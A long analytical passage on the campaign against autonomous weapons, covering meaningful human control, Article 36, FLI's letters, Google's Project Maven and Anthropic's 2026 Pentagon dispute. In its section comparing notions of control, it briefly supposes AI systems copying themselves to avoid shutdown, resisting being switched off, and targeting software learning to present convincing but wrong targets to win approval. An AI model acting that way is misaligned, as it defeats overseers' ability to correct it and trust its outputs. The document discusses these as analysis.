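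There were good reasons to doubt that software could identify lawful targets. It can distinguish a tank from a bus by shape, but shape does not reveal whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier about to surrender. Rosert and Sauer regard "civilian" as a loosely defined idea that depends on the situation, and they do not think programmers can translate it into software, either by writing rules or by training a system on examples.

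### If the sensors improve

Mines will never be able to tell civilians from combatants, but robots may learn to, which would undermine the legal argument against autonomous weapons. Campaigners had dealt with technical fixes before. They rejected self-destructing mines, and field surveys in Lebanon discredited the self-destruct mechanism of the M85 bomblet. In Lebanon, however, surveyors could count the bomblets that had failed to explode. With autonomous weapons, campaigners were predicting that a fix would fail, and anyone who builds a better sensor can dispute that prediction. In 2019 Rosert and Sauer thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that machines would acquire something like a commander's common sense, and opponents of a ban were already using that possibility in their arguments.

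A loitering munition is a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One existing type, the Israeli Harpy, homes in on radar signals without anyone choosing the target. A more advanced model might look for military vehicles. In a made-up example, human crews who attack vehicles from the air hit a civilian one by mistake in 6 attacks out of 100, the munition's first version does so in 9, and a later version with better cameras and software does so in 2.

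In 500 attacks, the crews would hit 30 civilian vehicles, the first version 45 and the later version 10. The argument from distinction counts against the first version. Once the later version is available, the same argument counts against the crews, because an army that must spare civilians has a reason to replace them. Under a ban, the crews would hit 20 more civilian vehicles, with people inside, than the later version would.

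Some doubts about civilians would remain. Two in 100 is an average, and if most of the mistakes happened when families were fleeing in lorries, it would still be wrong to use the munition there. And even if the munition correctly recognised a tank beside a clinic, the laws of war would require someone to weigh the military gain of hitting it against the harm to civilians, which is the rule of proportionality. But an army could meet both doubts by keeping the munition away from towns. Even the first version would hit no civilian vehicles in a desert that had none. Rosert and Sauer worried that campaigners who talked mostly about civilians would get limits on where armies may use such weapons instead of a ban.

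The objection about responsibility still holds even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes, though it may not require a ban. Someone should answer for the ten civilian vehicles, but it is unclear who if the commander did not pick them and the programmers did not foresee them. A legislature could settle this by making the commander answerable for everything the munition hits. It might even be easier to blame a commander who launched the weapon knowing its error rate than one who trusted an untested sensor.

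Better sensors strengthen the fears about escalation. More governments will want an accurate weapon that puts no crew at risk, and they may be readier to use it. Human crews mostly make mistakes independently, but every copy of the munition runs the same software. A single fault could therefore show up in all of them on the same afternoon, before officers on either side could call a halt. An average error rate of 2 in 100 in peacetime trials would give little warning of such a failure.

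### The argument from dignity

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with an objection that applies however accurate the weapons are. They argue that when a machine selects and kills a person, it reduces that person to an object, a data point processed without any understanding of what it means to take a life, and that a human should always make the decision to kill. The objection covers soldiers as well as civilians, so in the example the 490 accurate attacks are as wrong as the ten mistaken ones if there were people in the vehicles.

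Rosert and Sauer preferred the argument from dignity partly for a moral reason. The argument from distinction implies that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt, and they reject that. They also had a tactical reason, which was that better technology could invalidate the argument from distinction but not the argument from dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro of ICRAC had already made a similar case for dignity in 2012, and Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, took it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Rosert and Sauer complained that the legal argument kept drawing attention away from it. In August 2018, government experts in Geneva listed ten possible guiding principles for their work on autonomous weapons, of which five were legal and none mentioned dignity.

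Critics reply that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already rely on vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. A blunter objection is that the victim is dead whether a human or a machine did the killing. Rosert and Sauer give two answers. The first, taken from Asaro, is that without a deliberate human decision "the resulting deaths are meaningless and arbitrary". The second is that a society in which no soldier carries the burden of killing may lose touch with its own moral limits. The second answer seems better because it concerns people who are still alive and can change.

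They also expect the public to respond to arguments about dignity, and cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. These figures don't show whether dignity is the reason, because someone who fears a malfunction would answer the same way as someone who thinks being killed by a machine is degrading.

Anyone who thinks that a machine must never decide to kill has to accept that, in this example, 20 more civilian vehicles would be hit. One can accept this, as people accept that police may not torture a suspect even if it would save lives, but it would be hard to tell the families. The argument also gives little reason to object to a munition that destroys an unattended radar station. And it could also rule out ordinary artillery, since gunners who shell a map reference never see whom they kill either.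 A defender would say that the gunners at least decide to fire at that place at that moment. The dispute is therefore about how much of a decision a person has to make.

### Lasers, mines and robots compared

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the two earlier efforts that diplomats mention most often. The table shows their assessment at the time.

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
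|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots": vivid, but it sounds like science fiction |
| Evidence of victims | Very little from lasers, though everyone can imagine blindness | Hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs | No images or data, and no typical injury to expect |
| Clear category? | Yes | Yes | No, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon |
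| Legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Human control, which was not yet binding law |
| Leading state | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, then the Ottawa process | CCW |

They concluded that some of the older methods transferred well. Lobbying, expert briefings and a broad coalition had taught diplomats a great deal about autonomous weapons since 2014. The main argument transferred badly, as did the idea that there was a class of objects to ban. A landmine can be recognized by its appearance, but an autonomous aircraft may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the same aircraft may fly autonomously one day and under a pilot's control the next. This makes autonomous weapons hard to stigmatize, because people need to know what they are supposed to find repugnant.

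Their first recommendation was to argue from dignity. Their second was to stop asking only for a ban and to ask for a positive obligation, a rule that people must keep control over the use of force. (They also wanted to try majority voting in the CCW before leaving it.)

The comparison covers two successes and one unfinished campaign. Rosert and Sauer conclude that it confirms the need for the strategic components they studied, though it cannot show how much each one matters or which combinations are enough. Two successes are weak evidence that any component is necessary, since a campaign without it might also have won. The campaign to ban blinding lasers succeeded even though it could point to few victims, so a lack of victims cannot by itself defeat a campaign against autonomous weapons. The United States' willingness to give up blinding lasers may matter more.

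### The dispute over the name

Rosert and Sauer called the phrase "killer robots" a double-edged sword. Journalists liked it and often illustrated it with pictures of the killer android from the Terminator films. But it made the subject seem futuristic, which suited governments that wanted to say such weapons did not exist and that talks were premature. The diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is also flawed because it leaves out weapons that injure without killing, and people may object to autonomy in those as well.

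Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) are more severe in *When stigmatization does not work*. They accuse the coalition of "over-securitization". In international relations, to securitise an issue is to present it as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and they think the campaigners overdid it. They point out that a decade of campaigning had produced no international ban, but the campaigners' name for the weapons is only one possible reason. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a few governments that wanted to keep their options open could have blocked a ban regardless of the name.

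The coalition has kept its name, and campaigners could defend it by saying that academics who used more sober language had been ignored for years. Governments almost unanimously credit the coalition with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda, and the name must have helped people remember the coalition.

Illustrating articles about autonomous weapons with the Terminator harms public understanding of AI risk, though. The Terminator belongs to an army of machines that escaped its makers' control and turned on them, while Stop Killer Robots objects to weapons that do exactly what an officer wants. Readers who see the android may conclude that the two worries are the same, or that both are equally fanciful.

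### Article 36 proposes meaningful human control

The advice to demand a positive obligation came after Article 36, Moyes and Nash's group, had already done so. Its paper on British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), published in the month the coalition launched, placed the ban within a wider demand for "a positive obligation in international law". The paper proposed that human beings should keep every individual attack under "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 coined.

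Other campaigners adopted the idea of meaningful human control over the next six years. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), recommended requiring such control because it would protect human dignity, help armies comply with the law and make someone accountable. It listed dignity first, three years before Rosert and Sauer asked for dignity to come first. Hunt's handbook for campaigners, *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), included a message in which Mary Wareham wrote that the coalition still wanted a ban, as it had from the beginning, and that keeping meaningful human control was "the positive way of framing this goal".

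In November 2019 the coalition published its key elements for a treaty, which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had prepared. Human Rights Watch says the treaty would maintain meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. Rosert and Sauer welcomed this as a step towards their position. The campaigners had used dignity and human control for years alongside the danger to civilians, so they were not replacing one argument with another. But by 2019 human control had moved from one member's briefing paper to the centre of the proposed treaty.

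The idea of human control starts from two premises, which Article 36 (2016) set out for a CCW meeting in Geneva. First, most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Second, someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding what is going on, is not really in control. The second premise was aimed at officials, who often reassured the public that a person would always be "in the loop". Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had pointed out that this person might simply press the button "every time a light came on".

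Four things, according to Article 36, give a person real control.

The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Soldiers need to know how it will respond, its failures should not cause a disaster, and its operators should be able to understand how it works.

The user also needs accurate information about what the commander wants to achieve and avoid, what kinds of object the weapon will target, whether its blast is large or narrow, where it will operate, and who is likely to be there.

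Someone must then use that information to make a judgement while it is still current, and be able to step in if things change. A road that was empty when the commander looked at it may be full of refugees two hours later, or the commander may no longer want the attack.

Finally, people must be accountable, and they should include the commander as well as those who built and maintained the weapon or supplied the information.

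In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes divided these requirements into three stages. They wanted designers and trainers to prepare for human control before a war, commanders to exercise it during attacks, and courts or inquiries to enforce it afterwards. As evidence that scientists can restrain their own work, they mentioned the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

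### Why the law already assumes a person

Article 36 also argued that the laws of war are addressed to human beings, however clever machines become. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, gives duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must check that the target is military, choose their means with care and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. A munition that recognises the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process, not applying these rules, so the commander has to judge beforehand whether the result will be lawful.

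Much therefore depends on what counts as an "attack". An attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but it needs some limits in space and time, or the commander has nothing definite to judge. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of the word. If one "attack" could mean sending munitions to search for targets across a province for a week, a commander might approve the whole operation on a general estimate of the harm, and nobody would judge the individual killings within it. The group saw this as an answer to governments that relied on their own legal reviews of new weapons, because the weapons would loosen the test that the reviewers were applying.

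A government could answer that a commander who approves the week-long hunt has exercised human judgement, and that the Protocol does not limit how long an attack may last. Article 36 partly concedes this, accepting that existing law does not straightforwardly impose narrow limits, so it wanted states to agree on a new rule.

The rule would apply to how people use a weapon. In one case, a crew has located a column of tanks in open country and launches the later, more accurate version of the imaginary munition to search that spot for 15 minutes. In another, the crew sends the same munition over a populated district overnight to attack whatever it identifies as a military vehicle. A treaty that bans a category of objects has to treat both cases alike. Under a duty of human control, the first may well be acceptable and the second probably isn't, because in equally complex places a larger area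 and a longer search leave the commander with less control. A wider area might be acceptable at sea, where the munition would encounter fewer things.

This helped the CCW with its problem of definition. Delegates had argued about what autonomy is, at times in terms of free will, and about machines that did not yet exist. Article 36 suggested that they first define the weapons of concern as those that operate with some autonomy and without the necessary human control, and then work out what control was necessary. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer reported that the Geneva talks were moving in this direction.

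### Is it too vague?

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" usually complain that "meaningful" has no clear meaning. Article 36 replied that this was intentional, and its *Evaluating human control* openly treats the phrase as a placeholder. The group argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on the content, and that arguing over adjectives was a way of putting off reaching that agreement. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human meaning rather than an administrative requirement.

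This is a fair reply to someone who only dislikes the adjective, but a negotiator also worries that a placeholder lets governments accept the phrase without agreeing on what it means. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that people had begun to use it in different ways. Article 36 wanted control "over individual attacks", while others applied the phrase to the technology or to the wider situation. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a meeting in May 2014 to discuss the term, which led to its paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. John Borrie and Peter Herby, who had worked on the earlier bans with the ICRC, took part in the meeting alongside Moyes.

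According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the British government later agreed that no weapon should find, choose and strike its targets unless there was "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase was Britain's own, and "involvement" could mean much less than control. Campaigners welcomed the admission that there was a limit but complained that the government had not said where it was.

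A rule based on human control also makes stigma harder to create. People can easily condemn a forbidden object, but a photograph can't easily show that a commander had too little information. Rosert and Sauer recognised that stigma needs bright lines, but still recommended a rule based on control, presumably because they thought it was impossible to draw a bright line around the objects. The coalition's 2019 proposal would combine the two approaches by prohibiting weapons that operate without human control and imposing a duty to maintain control over the rest.

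### Beyond weapons

The best-documented link between meaningful human control and the wider AI debate is a research grant. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. The letter's research priorities included how to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* recounts that Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research and that Roff won part of it to develop the idea with Article 36. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended amount as $136,918 and lists the project under "AI Safety Research".

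According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the 37 projects funded in the same round included one by Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. So by 2015 one funder was treating control of weapons and alignment as parts of a single field. In this case, people worried about AI in general influenced the weapons debate by paying to develop an idea that a disarmament group had already introduced. The grants do not show that Fallenstein, or anyone else working on alignment, took anything from Article 36.

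Roff and Moyes wrote their conditions for technology of every kind before applying them to weapons, which made it easy for others to take them further. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, did so in 2018. They borrowed both the phrase "meaningful human control" and the problem from the weapons debate, found that the debate lacked a theory of what such control was, and proposed one that would also apply to self-driving cars. On their account, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and it must be possible to trace what it does back to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility.

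The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The people in charge should understand the system's limits, beware of trusting it too much and be able to override or stop it. The campaign group Article 36 had asked for much the same, but the similarity doesn't show that lawmakers got the idea from the group. A 1995 European directive on data protection already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. That was 18 years before Article 36 published its paper on British policy. Lawmakers worried about automated loan refusals could have arrived at human oversight without ever hearing of killer robots.

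### What alignment researchers mean by control

In one passage, Roff and Moyes come very close to alignment research. If a user's goal changes, they write, human control requires that the system "be aligned with that new goal", and the user should be able to check that this has happened. The similarity goes beyond the word "aligned", because alignment researchers want the same thing and find it hard to achieve. Like Roff and Moyes, they also want systems to be predictable and transparent. But engineers wanted that of bridges and boilers long before either group existed, so the overlap need not mean that one learned from the other.

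Elsewhere the two groups mean different things by "control". If the imaginary munition were perfectly aligned and hunted overnight exactly as its commander wished, it would satisfy an alignment researcher but violate Article 36's rule. If a company's programming system copied itself to other computers to avoid being shut down, an alignment researcher would call that a loss of control, but Article 36's rule would not apply because there was no attack.

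They also disagree about how to think of the machine. Article 36 insists that an autonomous weapon is a machine and warns diplomats against talking about "agents", since that would let people escape responsibility. Much of the fear of losing control comes from thinking of advanced AI as an agent, at least in the sense that it pursues goals. Such a system may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then reach its goal. For Article 36, the ability to intervene mainly requires a working communications link and someone with the time to use it. Since about 2023, some safety researchers have used "AI control" to mean safeguards designed to work even if the system tries to evade them, such as having a weaker but more trusted system check its work. Roff and Moyes had allowed for intervention by "another system", but they were thinking of machines too fast for people to supervise,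 not machines that might deceive them.

Both meanings apply to a system that helps an officer choose targets. Article 36 requires the officer to have accurate information, and in practice much of that information may come from software. If developers trained the software on how often officers approved its suggestions, it might learn to present targets that look convincing, whether or not they are military. The officer could study every file, take as much time as necessary and accept full responsibility, and still approve the wrong attack. Article 36's conditions would rule this out in principle, since they call for reliable and transparent technology. Whether anyone can build technology to that standard is partly a question for alignment research.

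## AI researchers and companies take up autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the campaign against autonomous weapons won the support of many people who build AI. According to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2015), the idea of an open letter came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He and the Australian researcher Toby Walsh presented the letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, which also paid for Heather Roff's work on human control, "helped organize" the letter, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) by the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark.

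About 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and 17,000 other people signed the call for a ban within six months, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). They included Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and 21 of his staff, as well as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Some of the signatories already feared much worse from AI than new weapons. Two founders and three advisers of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, also signed, according to the centre's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

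### The warning of an arms race

The signatories defined autonomous weapons much as the coalition did, but gave different reasons for a ban. Their text, also published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), predicted that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing the weapons. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, the signatories expected all significant military powers to mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them.

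The signatories did not mention the laws of war, and they mentioned civilians only once, to say that AI could make battlefields safer for them. Human Rights Watch had argued that machines could not tell a civilian from a soldier. The signatories instead feared machines that could assassinate a chosen person or kill the members of one ethnic group, which would require machines to tell people apart quite well. Better sensors therefore strengthen the signatories' argument, while weakening the coalition's argument that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

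The researchers also had a professional motive. They wrote that most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash. As precedents they cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers, but not those on landmines and cluster munitions. Only their demand, a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", clearly came from the disarmament campaigners. "Meaningful human control" was Article 36's phrase, but the researchers asked for less than the coalition did because they limited the ban to "offensive" weapons.

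If anyone can build these weapons from cheap parts, a treaty is more urgent but also harder to enforce, a difficulty the letter's signatories did not address. The ban on biological weapons, which they cited as a precedent, did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret programme after it joined.

A week later, Peter Asaro of ICRAC recalled the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in an article titled *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). Asaro had also been one of the first to argue from dignity, so the two camps' arguments overlapped.

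In August 2017, 116 people, including Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, signed a second letter, this time to the UN, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). They warned of wars fought at speeds "faster than humans can comprehend" and of weapons that hackers could turn to other uses. The famous names drew attention, but some of the coverage was wrong about who was behind the campaign. One technology site headlined its report *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch and its partners had formed that campaign nearly five years earlier.

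### Slaughterbots

That November Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film he wrote with Matt Wood. In it, a company boss shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces, evades capture and carries an explosive charge (Crowder 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The drone blows open a dummy's head, and the boss boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell warns that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and made smaller.

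Russell's own research centre credits the film only to him and the institute in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), but people often credit it to the coalition. The Conversation, for example, introduced it as the work of the "Campaign Against Killer Robots". The mistake is understandable because Russell and the institute showed the film in Geneva at an event the coalition hosted during the UN talks (Common Dreams, 2017).

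The coalition's own statement after those talks was much drier. Under a headline about weapons of mass destruction, Common Dreams reported that the coalition had asked governments to say where they drew the line on autonomy and how they would keep meaningful human control. The coalition's own film, the 2022 documentary *Immoral Code*, was about whether people should create a power to kill without human control, a moral question that arises even if nobody ever builds a swarm.

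Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and another co-founder of the institute, later explained why such drones might count as weapons of mass destruction. One person could kill thousands with a swarm, whereas with most weapons the number of deaths depends on how many people take part in the attack. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he guessed that a drone might cost $100. If half of them failed, the drones would cost $200 per death, and he doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a shipping container.

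A critic replied that $100 drones fly only about 100 metres, that people would go indoors once the explosions began, and that ordering hundreds of thousands of killing machines was far beyond a terrorist group's abilities. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were a greater danger than terrorists, but thought the critic otherwise underestimated how much the weapons would improve. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* sets conditions for a global catastrophe that are harder to meet, including drones that cost under a dollar, defences that lag behind, and general AI that arrives late. It concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival.

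Since then, cheap drones have killed large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine, though mostly with pilots steering them. The film correctly predicted that the drones would be cheap and numerous, but nobody has yet carried out the massacre of selected civilians that made it frightening.

### Allies outside the coalition

The institute and the coalition worked together for years without formal ties. In 2015 the coalition welcomed the open letter as a call from outside, although Russell and Roff had spoken at the UN meeting on autonomous weapons that April. In 2017 the coalition gave the institute a place to show its film.

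In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, whose signatories promised not to help anyone make, sell or use such weapons. More than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals signed, according to Common Dreams (2018). The signatories listed on the pledge include two coalition members, Article 36 and the United Nations Association – UK. In its *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories*, delivered at the UN talks that August, the institute spoke for itself and nearly 4,000 researchers.

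In 2020 the institute supported the coalition's goal but was still not a member. The two grew closer after that. When the institute released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* in December 2021, it asked its readers to sign a petition by Amnesty International, a coalition member, and announced a panel with Richard Moyes and an ICRC lawyer (Future of Life Institute, 2021).

By 2024 the institute had adopted much of the disarmament campaigners' programme. Its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes a likely treaty that would prohibit systems that target people or work without meaningful human control, and limit where and for how long armies could use the rest. The guide also points out, for diplomats who wanted a definition before negotiations, that the talks on cluster munitions had opened without one. The institute named an earlier treaty as a model here, which is direct evidence that it borrowed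 a way to negotiate. But it had already wanted a ban for nine years, and its fear of an arms race came from elsewhere.

### A rehearsal for governing more powerful AI

The institute also cared about autonomous weapons for a reason the coalition did not share: governments that agreed to limit them might learn how to agree on limits for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

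Aguirre's 2020 essay seems to be the first full written version of this argument. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them seemed to him to doubt that the issue mattered. He argued that autonomous weapons and advanced AI raise similar problems: rivals are tempted to race, secrecy is likely, and people may not be able to predict or stop what the machines do. In both cases, the danger comes at first from systems that work badly, and later from systems that work well. He added that civilian bodies that discuss AI usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they gain no practice with the hardest cases. Negotiating over autonomous weapons would provide that practice, and Aguirre expected an agreement to be comparatively easy because the public and most AI researchers disliked the weapons.

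He also saw that autonomous weapons pose a technical problem that worries researchers who fear loss of control over AI. An officer needs to know what such a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict its behavior can exploit it. Makers of weapons that will fight each other therefore have a reason to make them less predictable, and the weapons may also react too fast for anyone to intervene.

Besides the rehearsal argument, Aguirre argued that the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the soldiers' lives that robots saved. If robots saved 50,000 soldiers in a war but raised the chance of it turning nuclear and killing a billion people by more than 1 in 20,000, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show whether the chance would rise at all. Soon after the 2017 letter, Bogosian had argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that the chance of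 nuclear war might fall, because governments can pay each other for lost machines but not for lost soldiers.

Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman who had begun writing a research proposal for the US Army, thought people could learn about AI safety from developing autonomous weapons, an opportunity that a ban would remove. He expected armed forces to test AI under unusually strict safety requirements, with ethics panels watching, and thought safety researchers should help them. He also doubted that a ban was achievable, since arms control seemed to work only when the weapons were not vital to a country's security.

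One reader of Aguirre's essay put the chance that companies or scientists would build the first AGI, for profit or research, at 30 per cent or more, and did not see how a treaty about warfare would help in that case. He also feared that if the first AI regulation was badly drafted and companies found it costly and pointless, they would resist the next one, which might matter more. He wanted to see a workable text before anyone campaigned. He thought requiring a "human in the loop" was useless because that person might simply approve everything, as Article 36 had warned in 2013.

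In 2020 Aguirre was a leading advocate of a treaty on autonomous weapons and also worried about AGI. He accepted that negotiating over weapons would be less useful practice for AGI if private companies developed it. He disagreed with the argument about goodwill, because he thought one agreement usually makes the next one easier. When a critic asked whether the Mine Ban Treaty, the campaigners' favourite precedent, had taught anyone anything useful for AGI, he replied that landmines were the wrong comparison and the Biological Weapons Convention a better one.

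Events have so far favoured the critics on the treaty. More than 120 countries supported negotiations by May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), but no treaty had been agreed, and the governments best able to build the weapons are the hardest to persuade. Computer Weekly reported that Aguirre himself called the CCW process "a dead end" because of its consensus rule. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues think the weapons are already too numerous and too useful to ban, and want limits on their use and autonomy instead. If autonomous weapons were the easy case, the prospects for the hard one look worse, though a defender could say that this was useful to learn.

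There is little sign that the campaign used up anyone's goodwill. Governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. There is also little sign that the weapons talks served as a precedent, since the AI Act exempts military systems, as one would expect from Aguirre's account of civilian bodies.

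The claim that autonomous weapons are a small part of the total risk has gained influence. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained in *Position* that autonomous weapons got little attention compared with AGI, even though their dangers were nearer and depended on fewer assumptions. The institute has also put much of its effort into superintelligence.

### Google and Project Maven

Few of the researchers who signed letters had been asked to build a weapon, so they risked little by signing. Google's staff had a more immediate choice, because their company supplied some of the software for Project Maven. The US Defense Department had begun the project in 2017 to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage using AI. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war".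 They asked him to cancel the work and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare.

This went well beyond what Stop Killer Robots wanted, as the coalition does not oppose military AI in general. Maven helped analysts watch video and did not fire at anything, and Google defended the contract on those grounds.

ICRAC's members supported the staff anyway. In an open letter that May, they argued that software which flags objects for an analyst could become the basis for weapons that find their own targets. They were also concerned that armed forces might combine Google's data about ordinary people with surveillance footage. They asked Google to end the contract and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, and more than a thousand academics eventually signed the letter. The argument that analysis could lead to autonomous targeting made Maven relevant to the campaign,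 though the employees had protested before ICRAC made it.

In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Its employees deserve most of the credit, since some had resigned and the company needed people with their skills. The campaigners supported them from outside and gained some recruits, including Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven and later joined ICRAC and spoke for Stop Killer Robots. The coalition "actively seeks out technology workers and companies as allies", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*.

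The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors. Google's promise not to work on weapons, made in response to the protest, lasted nearly seven years, until the company dropped it in February 2025.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A year after Google gave up its promise, Anthropic refused to drop narrower limits on the military's use of its Claude models. The company had a military contract worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. He demanded that Anthropic remove both exclusions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

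Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before the deadline. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, gives two reasons for excluding fully autonomous weapons. The first is that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", so using them in such weapons would endanger American soldiers and civilians. The second is that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day.

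Neither reason amounts to support for a ban. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that he had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He didn't mention a treaty, the laws of war, human dignity or any disarmament group. Anthropic repeated the point about reliability in a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie (2026).

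A reader on an effective altruism forum found it odd that the statement excluded mass surveillance out of moral conviction, while its objection to autonomous weapons amounted to "not wrong but early". That reading seems right. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, and nothing he wrote suggests that better models would change his mind. He objected to autonomous weapons because the models and safeguards were not ready.

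His remark about soldiers' judgement resembles what campaigners have said since 2012, and Roff and Moyes had listed reliable technology among their conditions for human control. But any engineer who knew how often the models made mistakes could have reached the same view. There is no good evidence, such as shared people or a named precedent, that the company took its reasons from the campaign. Its reasons are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, who also worry about situations that a system's training did not cover.

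The department treated the refusal as an attempt to control the armed forces. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the talks, called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

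The judges in the majority were also worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong target, but the judges accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The government also feared that a model would refuse to attack the correct target. The usual definition of alignment doesn't specify whose wishes a model should follow when its developer and user want different things.

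The dispute also bears on Aguirre's argument. His critics were right that private companies would lead in building advanced AI, but a government then tried to dictate the terms on which one of them supplied it to the military. No international rule on autonomous weapons existed to settle the dispute. The department asked for every lawful use, so a treaty that bound the United States and banned fully autonomous weapons would have excluded them from its demand.

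In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026). The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

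## Treaty talks in Geneva and New York, 2013 to 2026

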